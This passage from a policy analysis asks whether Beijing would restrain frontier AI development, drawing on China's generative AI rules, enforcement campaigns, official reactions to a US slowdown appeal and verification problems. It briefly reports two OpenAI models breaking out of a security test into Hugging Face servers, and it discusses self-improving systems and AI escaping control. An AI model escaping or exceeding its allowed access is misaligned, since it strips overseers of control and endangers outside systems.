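The measures do affect training by restricting the data and models a provider can use. Article 7 requires a provider to use lawfully obtained data and models, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Article 19 lets inspectors ask where the training data came from, how workers labelled them and how the algorithms operate. These duties fall on companies that offer a public service, but a laboratory that hopes to release a model later has to consider them from the start, because it would be expensive to discover after months of training that part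 of the data was illegal.

The measures don't limit the number of chips a company may use, or the size or capabilities of its models. The exemption also covers a company's internal use of its models. A company could train a model far more capable than any it had released, and use it to help design the next one, without registering either under these rules.

### Registration before release

A company must go through the CAC before it releases a chatbot to the public. Under Article 17, companies must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This seems to cover a general chatbot that can discuss politics with millions of people, but probably not a tool that designs machine parts.

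By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to offer services to the public. Sun and Zeng caution that some of them may have filed voluntarily. Under the rules, the procedure is a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence for any company that cannot launch without it. App stores help enforce it. Huawei, for example, added a special review of registration and labelling to its store during the 2026 campaign.

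The CAC could use this procedure to hold back new chatbots, much as the NPPA held back new games. Such a freeze would have the same weakness, because existing services could continue. Laboratories could also keep training models to release after it ended.

Whether Article 17 requires an assessment depends on a service's possible influence on the public, not on how dangerous the model is. A model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks does not need an assessment if the company keeps it for its own staff, while a much weaker chatbot that answers questions about the news would need one.

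### Content rules, labels and AI companions

Once a service is running, the company is responsible for what it generates. The *Interim Measures* require services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods. Since September 2025, separate rules have required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded labels. These labels make fake videos easier for viewers and platforms to recognise, but do not stop people from making them.

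In April 2026 the authorities, led by the CAC, published rules on humanlike AI, meaning services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. According to Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), the rules prohibit content that provokes extreme emotions in minors or creates an unhealthy dependence that damages real relationships. They also bar companies from training future models on sensitive conversations with users. The rules do not cover workplace and productivity agents, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

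The large companies withdrew products by 15 July, when the rules took effect. ByteDance announced that Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, would stop letting users design their own characters, including virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, on that date. Alibaba said it would disable Qwen's humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its broader agent functions by the 15th. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June. ByteDance told Doubao's users only that it was adjusting the chatbot's functions, but the rules were almost certainly the reason, since they took effect the day the feature was due to close.

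Users protested at losing their chat histories, so the companies evidently gave up something people valued. It is harder to tell whether users changed their habits, as it was with the limits on children's gaming. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, where ByteDance might apply the rules more carefully or continue the same business under another name.

### The removal campaign of 2026

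Officials can also take a product offline after its release. In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign against improper uses of AI, similar to the enforcement campaigns in the platform cases. It targeted services that were unregistered, filtered content poorly or failed to label their output. According to Global Times, the CAC announced that more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, had been removed in the first phase. The agency also said that more than 26,000 accounts had been suspended and six million pieces of content deleted.

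The campaign later focused on disinformation, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. On 2 September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported new totals of 5.61 million pieces of content, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps.

The regulator produced all of these counts, and state media published them without an independent check. A "product" could be a chatbot with thousands of users or a single agent that almost nobody had opened, so the 14,000 removals could have affected a large or a very small part of the industry. The CAC's published examples suggest that many targets were minor, such as accounts that imitated public figures and websites whose AI characters produced sexual material. The announcements named DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which all develop large models, as companies that had improved their compliance.

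Two of the campaign's actions concerned development more directly. The CAC took down nine open-source datasets it called illegal, and officials in Zhejiang province checked the security of training data. Developers might have trained models on such datasets. Global Times does not explain what was wrong with them, but given the campaign's aims, the CAC more likely objected to their content than to the capabilities they might give a model.

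The authorities have similar powers over individual companies. They can suspend a provider that refuses to correct a violation, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. A domestic company whose chatbot goes offline can still work on its next model while it negotiates the chatbot's return.

### Controlling use and controlling development

These powers are extensive, but most of them govern the use of AI, meaning what a product may do and who may have access to it. Controls on development would limit how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may improve it. A state can therefore be very strict about use while its companies build more powerful models as fast as they can.

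| Stage | Who has acted | What officials can stop | Effect on the growth of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | CAC, customs | Orders and imports | Can slow it, whatever the model's risks |
| Foreign takeovers | NDRC | A sale to a foreign buyer | Less foreign money and expertise |
| Training | CAC and other agencies | Use of unlawful data by providers | No limit on scale or ability |
| Registration | CAC | A public launch | Can delay income, but not training |
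| Content and labelling | CAC and other agencies | Particular outputs and features | Cost of compliance |
| Removal | CAC, app stores | Public access to a product | Loss of users and income |

If a laboratory doubled the computing power behind its models every six months, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would probably learn of a new model when the laboratory applied to release it. The CAC could demand better filters or refuse the launch, but no rule described here would require the laboratory to stop doubling its computing power. A shortage of Nvidia H200 chips might force the laboratory to slow down, but it would slow careful and reckless laboratories alike and would not affect one with enough Chinese chips.

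Rules on use can still slow development a little. Engineers who build political filters have less time to improve the model's reasoning, and a ban on training with sensitive conversations removes data a company might have wanted. The effect cannot have been very large, since DeepSeek built its R1 model while the 2023 measures were in force.

None of these rules or reported orders limits a training run for safety reasons. The chip restrictions may have shrunk or delayed some runs, but their apparent purpose was to reduce dependence on American technology. A secret order to a laboratory is possible, since the CAC's instruction about the RTX Pro 6000D became known only through leaks. But such leaks also make it less likely that officials could halt a major project in secret.

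A rule that did control development might require permission for any training run above a certain size, or tests for dangerous abilities before a company could continue. Officials would then need to know which laboratories were planning large runs. They already collect some of this information, because a company asking to buy H200 chips must state how many it wants and what they are for. So far they have reportedly used these requests to ration American chips, but the same procedure could one day help them limit training.

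## Whether Beijing would slow the development of advanced AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on the leading AI laboratories to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei wanted the rest of the world to follow eventually and acknowledged that this would require China's cooperation. But he also urged Washington to further restrict China's access to advanced chips and to stop Chinese developers from training cheaper models on the answers of American ones. He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years (Exame, 2026).

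Chinese officials were therefore rejecting a combination of two proposals, a slower race and a longer American lead. Their answer is weaker evidence of whether they would accept a pause that bound both countries equally and left out the chip controls.

### What officials said

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. He also called for open and inclusive development, Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. In these remarks, Guo attacked the American appeal but made no commitment about the speed of Chinese research.

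On the same day, China published a new edition of its AI safety governance framework, which an official standards body drafted under the CAC's guidance. The framework describes a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself and the new version does the same. Amodei had cited the same danger as a reason for caution. The 2025 edition had already warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humans for control (Mint, 2026).

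The framework maps risks and suggests how to deal with them. Press accounts of it mention no limit on how fast companies may develop models or how large the models may be. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, still saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, according to comments in the Guardian relayed by the Greek news site Enikos.

Other officials gave more weight to speed. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a 13 September article that AI was the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He also listed threats from AI to Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military. At a conference in July, Xi Jinping had said that AI must always remain under human control and compared it to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily.

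Xi repeated the point about human control when he met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. He asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Global Times article, which draws on the official Xinhua agency, does not mention the military agreement.

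Even if both governments keep to Bessent's version, it limits how armed forces use AI, not how laboratories develop it. Trump also told the same summit that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, the most concrete result so far (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

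### Party and state media

State media were harsher than the Foreign Ministry. In an editorial on 14 September, China Daily called the American proposal "self-serving" and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But the editorial said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted only its rivals to.

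Ma's prediction has not held up well. At the end of November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI described how its own pause in September had put it at a disadvantage against competitors. These are the companies' own accounts, but they weaken the claim that the American appeal was only a trick.

The most striking commentary appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers translate the term more loosely as an "intelligence burst". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers the warning the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not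 call for a slowdown, and it may reflect the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

Earlier pieces on the journal's website had said openly that development should continue. A July commentary on Xi's horse metaphor, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), argued that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is reckless. On 1 December, Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, called for more regulation in a People's Daily article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*. He wanted safety requirements covering a model's whole life, from research to retirement, and official admission rules for high-risk uses. Rules on research could directly affect training, which China's current rules on generative AI mostly avoid regulating. But these were only proposals, and he did not call for AI development to slow down.

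### Advisers, scientists and engineers

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, bluntly rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," he said, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the South China Morning Post. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of development. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, in which strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

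However, Gao would allow restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. A model that trains its own successor could easily fall into this category, so his position is compatible with a strict limit on that line of research.

Other Chinese experts worry more. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the Hong Kong panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would break through the limits they had set. In July the AI researcher Zeng Yi told a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Western colleagues in London in April. They warned in a joint statement that groups with little technical skill might acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's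 summary, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

Engineers at Chinese companies mostly resented the appeal. Exame quotes Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, as saying that a pause is manageable for people who already have resources but not for those still building their careers.

None of these people was announcing policy, but their views still matter. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi and that intellectual leaders help shape it. If so, the disagreement between Gao and Xue is partly about which ideas will reach the leaders.

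### Reasons to expect another crackdown

Frontier AI shares some of the features that made platforms easy to restrain. China had more than 5,300 AI companies by September 2025, according to industry ministry figures in CCID's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026). Few of them can train a frontier model. To stop the largest training runs, officials would probably have to restrain only about ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, which yielded during the crackdown.

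These companies also need official permission to import chips, release chatbots and sell shares. Suppose a laboratory needs another 20,000 chips for its next model, a licence for its next chatbot and a Shanghai listing to pay for both. Officials could make all three approvals conditional on a halt to training, and they would not need a new law to do it.

The state may soon have more control over computing power too. In October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for an integrated national computing network, as Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* explains. If most large data centres joined it, officials might more easily see who was using them. On a visit to a computing hub a week later, Xi warned against "disorderly expansion", almost the same words the Party had used against the platforms in 2020. He was probably worried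 about wasteful building rather than dangerous models, but officials would recognise the phrase from the crackdown.

Beijing might also slow AI development for political reasons. A common explanation of the crackdown is that the Party would not tolerate private companies with too much power. A laboratory whose models could do the work of many thousands of engineers, or break into government networks, would be a greater challenge to the Party than an e-commerce platform. In his article, Chen Yixin named Party rule as something AI could threaten, though he was especially concerned about foreign adversaries exploiting the technology.

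Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, supports part of this argument, though no author cited here makes all of it. According to Enikos, Su told the Guardian that the state's central control over infrastructure and economic activity would let it intervene after a serious AI incident. He did not expect Beijing to accept a slowdown on American companies' terms.

### A rival that would keep going

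Su's explanation is that Beijing regards AI as essential to national sovereignty and suspects the Americans of trying to lock in their lead. Ant, Alibaba and the tutoring companies raised neither concern. When regulators stopped Ant's share sale, no American company could take over its business in China.

To see how rivalry affects the choice, suppose the Chinese laboratories are 26 weeks behind, both sides progress at the same speed, and a pause lasts six weeks, the minimum delay Anthropic announced.

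| Who pauses | China's distance behind |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 26 weeks |
| Only the United States | 20 weeks |
| Only China | 32 weeks |
| Both | 26 weeks |

Beijing would benefit most if the United States paused alone. Although China stood to gain from a voluntary American slowdown, Amodei's appeal met with hostility, largely because of the chip controls in his essay. A joint pause would leave the gap between the two countries unchanged, so Beijing would agree only if it valued the extra safety or got something else in return.

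American leaders use the same reasoning about China. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She considers many American fears exaggerated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but the extra power cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips. If Washington always wants a larger lead, as she suggests, Beijing has little reason to expect restraint to earn it better treatment.

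Fear of a rival's technology can even speed up development. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically. According to Mint, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) said it had.

### AI Plus

The state also promotes AI. Its AI Plus policy aims to spread the technology through manufacturing, services and public administration, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for extending the policy. In a Party magazine feature, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026) wants the state to concentrate national resources on AI and move China from follower to leader. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state telecoms research institute, wrote in *Qiushi* that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question (*准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, 2026).

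Many officials now have a stake in the AI industry's success. 贵阳日报 (2026) reports that Guangdong's core AI industry grew by more than 40% in 2025, to over 300 billion yuan. Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day at the start of 2024 and 140 trillion a day in March 2026, or 1,400 times as many. Local governments offer AI companies money and cheap premises. Officials who have spent years attracting a laboratory to their city will be reluctant to report it for breaking a limit on training.

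But AI Plus is mainly about using AI, and people can use the models they already have. A factory that checks parts for cracks with a camera would be little affected if Alibaba postponed its next model by a year. A guest on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* described the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost anything a person can do at a computer, as a particular American focus. If China's leaders care more about factories than about such a system, they would lose less by pausing the development of more advanced models than the size of the industry suggests.

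Chinese laboratories want to do more than put AI in factories. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself. In September Z.ai announced that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan and would spend 60% of it, or about 20 billion, on its next model and a "fully self-training" system. The new safety framework, published a day later, included a warning about this kind of research. Tang also promised to invest billions of dollars in understanding how AI makes decisions.

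### Checking a laboratory and recalling a model

Compliance with an order to pause would be hard to check because the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions. A laboratory with 10,000 chips could tell inspectors that 7,000 were serving customers while secretly using 3,000 of those 7,000 for training, and the building would look the same from outside. Inspectors would need records of what each chip was doing and the skill to spot a false record.

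Inspectors could not look only for very large data centres either. In *Qiushi*, the network scientist Liu Yunjie cited tests in which computers 2,000 kilometres apart trained a model at 98% of the efficiency of a single site. At that rate, a run that takes 50 days at one site would take about 51 days across two. Liu wants the state to build a faster network, so he has reason to quote good results. Small tests also may not predict how a frontier run would perform. Inspectors could, however, look for large flows of data between the sites.

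Open release also makes AI harder to control. JPMorgan analysts, whom Qi quotes, observed that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the best American models and are free to download. Officials can't recall downloaded copies, and adapting one takes far less computing power than training a much better model. Open release therefore undermines limits on using existing models more than limits on developing more advanced ones.

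The state could stop future open releases without stopping research. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Such limits would keep powerful models from some dangerous users as well as from China's competitors.

### Comparing the cases

The table rates the five main crackdown cases and frontier AI on four features that could affect whether Beijing imposes restraints. The ratings are judgements based on the events described earlier, and some are debatable.

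| Case | Foreign competition | Visible harm in China | State interest in growth | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's share sale | Low, though officials wanted a listing at home | Moderate: earlier online lending had collapsed | Moderate | High: one sale on a public date |
| Alibaba's exclusive dealing | Low | Moderate: merchants and rivals complained | Moderate | Moderate: many demands were oral |
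| Didi's data and listing | Low in ride-hailing, but rivalry over data | Low | Moderate | High for the app ban, low for data handling |
| For-profit tutoring | Low | High: pressure and expense for families | Low | High for chains, low for private tutors |
| Children's gaming | Low | High: many parents complained | Low for children's play | High for accounts, low for children |
| Frontier AI | High | Low so far | High | Low inside laboratories |

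Frontier AI is the only case with strong foreign competition in the activity the state would restrain. It has also caused little visible harm, officials have a strong interest in its growth, and compliance with limits would be hard to check. All four ratings count against a slowdown, so the table can't show which matters most. If Beijing refuses to pause AI, the reason might be American competition, the AI Plus policy or the lack of serious harm from AI in China.

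Five cases are also very few, since four features that can each be high or low give sixteen combinations, and the crackdown covers at most five of them. The cases are not independent, because the same leaders acted within the same ten months after the same political signal. The state also acted in all five. Learning what makes it hold back would require cases in which it considered acting and decided not to, and officials rarely publish those.

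The crackdown left alone industries such as robotics and semiconductors, which compete with foreign companies and which officials are keen to see grow. This is weak evidence that Beijing spares industries it considers strategic, since these industries may simply have had fewer angry customers.

Officials later helped end a price war among food-delivery companies. Like AI developers, those companies were in a race, but no foreign rival stood to gain when the race ended. Leaders also accepted some delay in AI when they restricted purchases of Nvidia chips for the sake of self-sufficiency, but nobody yet knows whether they would accept a delay for safety.

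### An accident in China

A serious accident at home could change the leaders' calculation fastest. If a Chinese company's AI agent shut down the payment systems of several cities for two days while doing an ordinary task, the harm would be public and fall on Chinese citizens, and leaders could not easily blame the United States. Angela Zhang's theory predicts a sudden and severe response to such an accident.

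Regulators might still respond to an accident involving an AI agent without slowing work on the next model. They would probably begin with what they can do in a day, such as taking the agent offline, summoning executives and freezing new registrations. They would be more likely to order a stop to training if investigators traced the accident to something the company did during development, or if the accident happened in a laboratory before any release.

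Accidents abroad have had less effect. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong Yan (2026) treated loss of control as a real risk but insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. Zhong blamed the accident on lax American regulation. A foreign accident can thus strengthen the belief that China's own system is safer.

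Leaders might also not hear about a near miss. A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Guardian that Chinese companies do less voluntary testing than American ones and that neither government seemed ready for an AI system escaping control. A company that found something alarming would risk its licences by reporting it.

Job losses would create pressure more slowly. The economist Zhou, in *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform*, warns that AI could cut wages and consumer demand faster than it creates new income. China's leaders were worried enough about employment to end the platform crackdown, so they might also limit how quickly companies replace workers with AI, which they could do without restricting the training of new models.

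### Catching up with the United States

Parity with the United States could make Beijing either more or less willing to slow AI development. Chinese laboratories often justify speed by saying that they are behind, an argument that would lose its force once they caught up. They would also see the dangers of the most capable models first-hand. Qian told Mint that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. Equal limits would also be easier to accept in negotiations if neither side were ahead.

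But if China had just caught up, it might see a chance to lead. It would also need American chips less, so Washington would have less to offer in return for restraint. This last effect may well be the strongest, because access to chips is one of the few things China wants from the United States in this field.

Observers disagree on how close parity is. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap in overall performance at 2.7%. Qian cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and puts China months behind. Both measures can be right, because two models can score almost the same on an easy test while one is much better at difficult work. If leaders relied on the AI Index, they might think they had caught up years sooner than if they relied on the Epoch index.

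### An agreement both sides could check

A verified agreement would most directly address the fear that a rival will keep developing advanced AI. It would have to cover which chips each country has, where they are and how they are being used. Beijing would need to let outsiders see facilities that Liu and others describe as a matter of national security. Washington would need to open its own facilities too, and Trump's opposition to global rules is another obstacle.

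OpenAI has proposed one possible tool. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman asked developers, in an essay of 30 November, to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds (summarised in 機器之心's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線*). The thresholds would be set partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations. OpenAI said it would publish its own progress.

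Perplexity could give American and Chinese laboratories a common scale, but only if they tested their models on the same text and divided it into tokens in comparable ways. Published scores could support an agreement, but they would not reveal a hidden model, so inspectors would still have to count chips and check training records.

The two governments are far from this. Their safety channel might let them warn each other about an accident, and they are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued new rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, giving Beijing another reason to suspect that safety talks are a cover for containing China.

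A narrow limit seems more likely than a general slowdown. Beijing could restrict systems that rewrite their own goals or train their successors while encouraging other AI development. The September framework already identifies this danger, and even Gao Wen, who opposes slowing down, would permit restrictions on such systems. An agency could adopt the limit without admitting that the Americans were right about the pace of AI. Z.ai's self-training project would be an early test because the company has announced its plan and budget, which makes the project easy for the CAC to identify.
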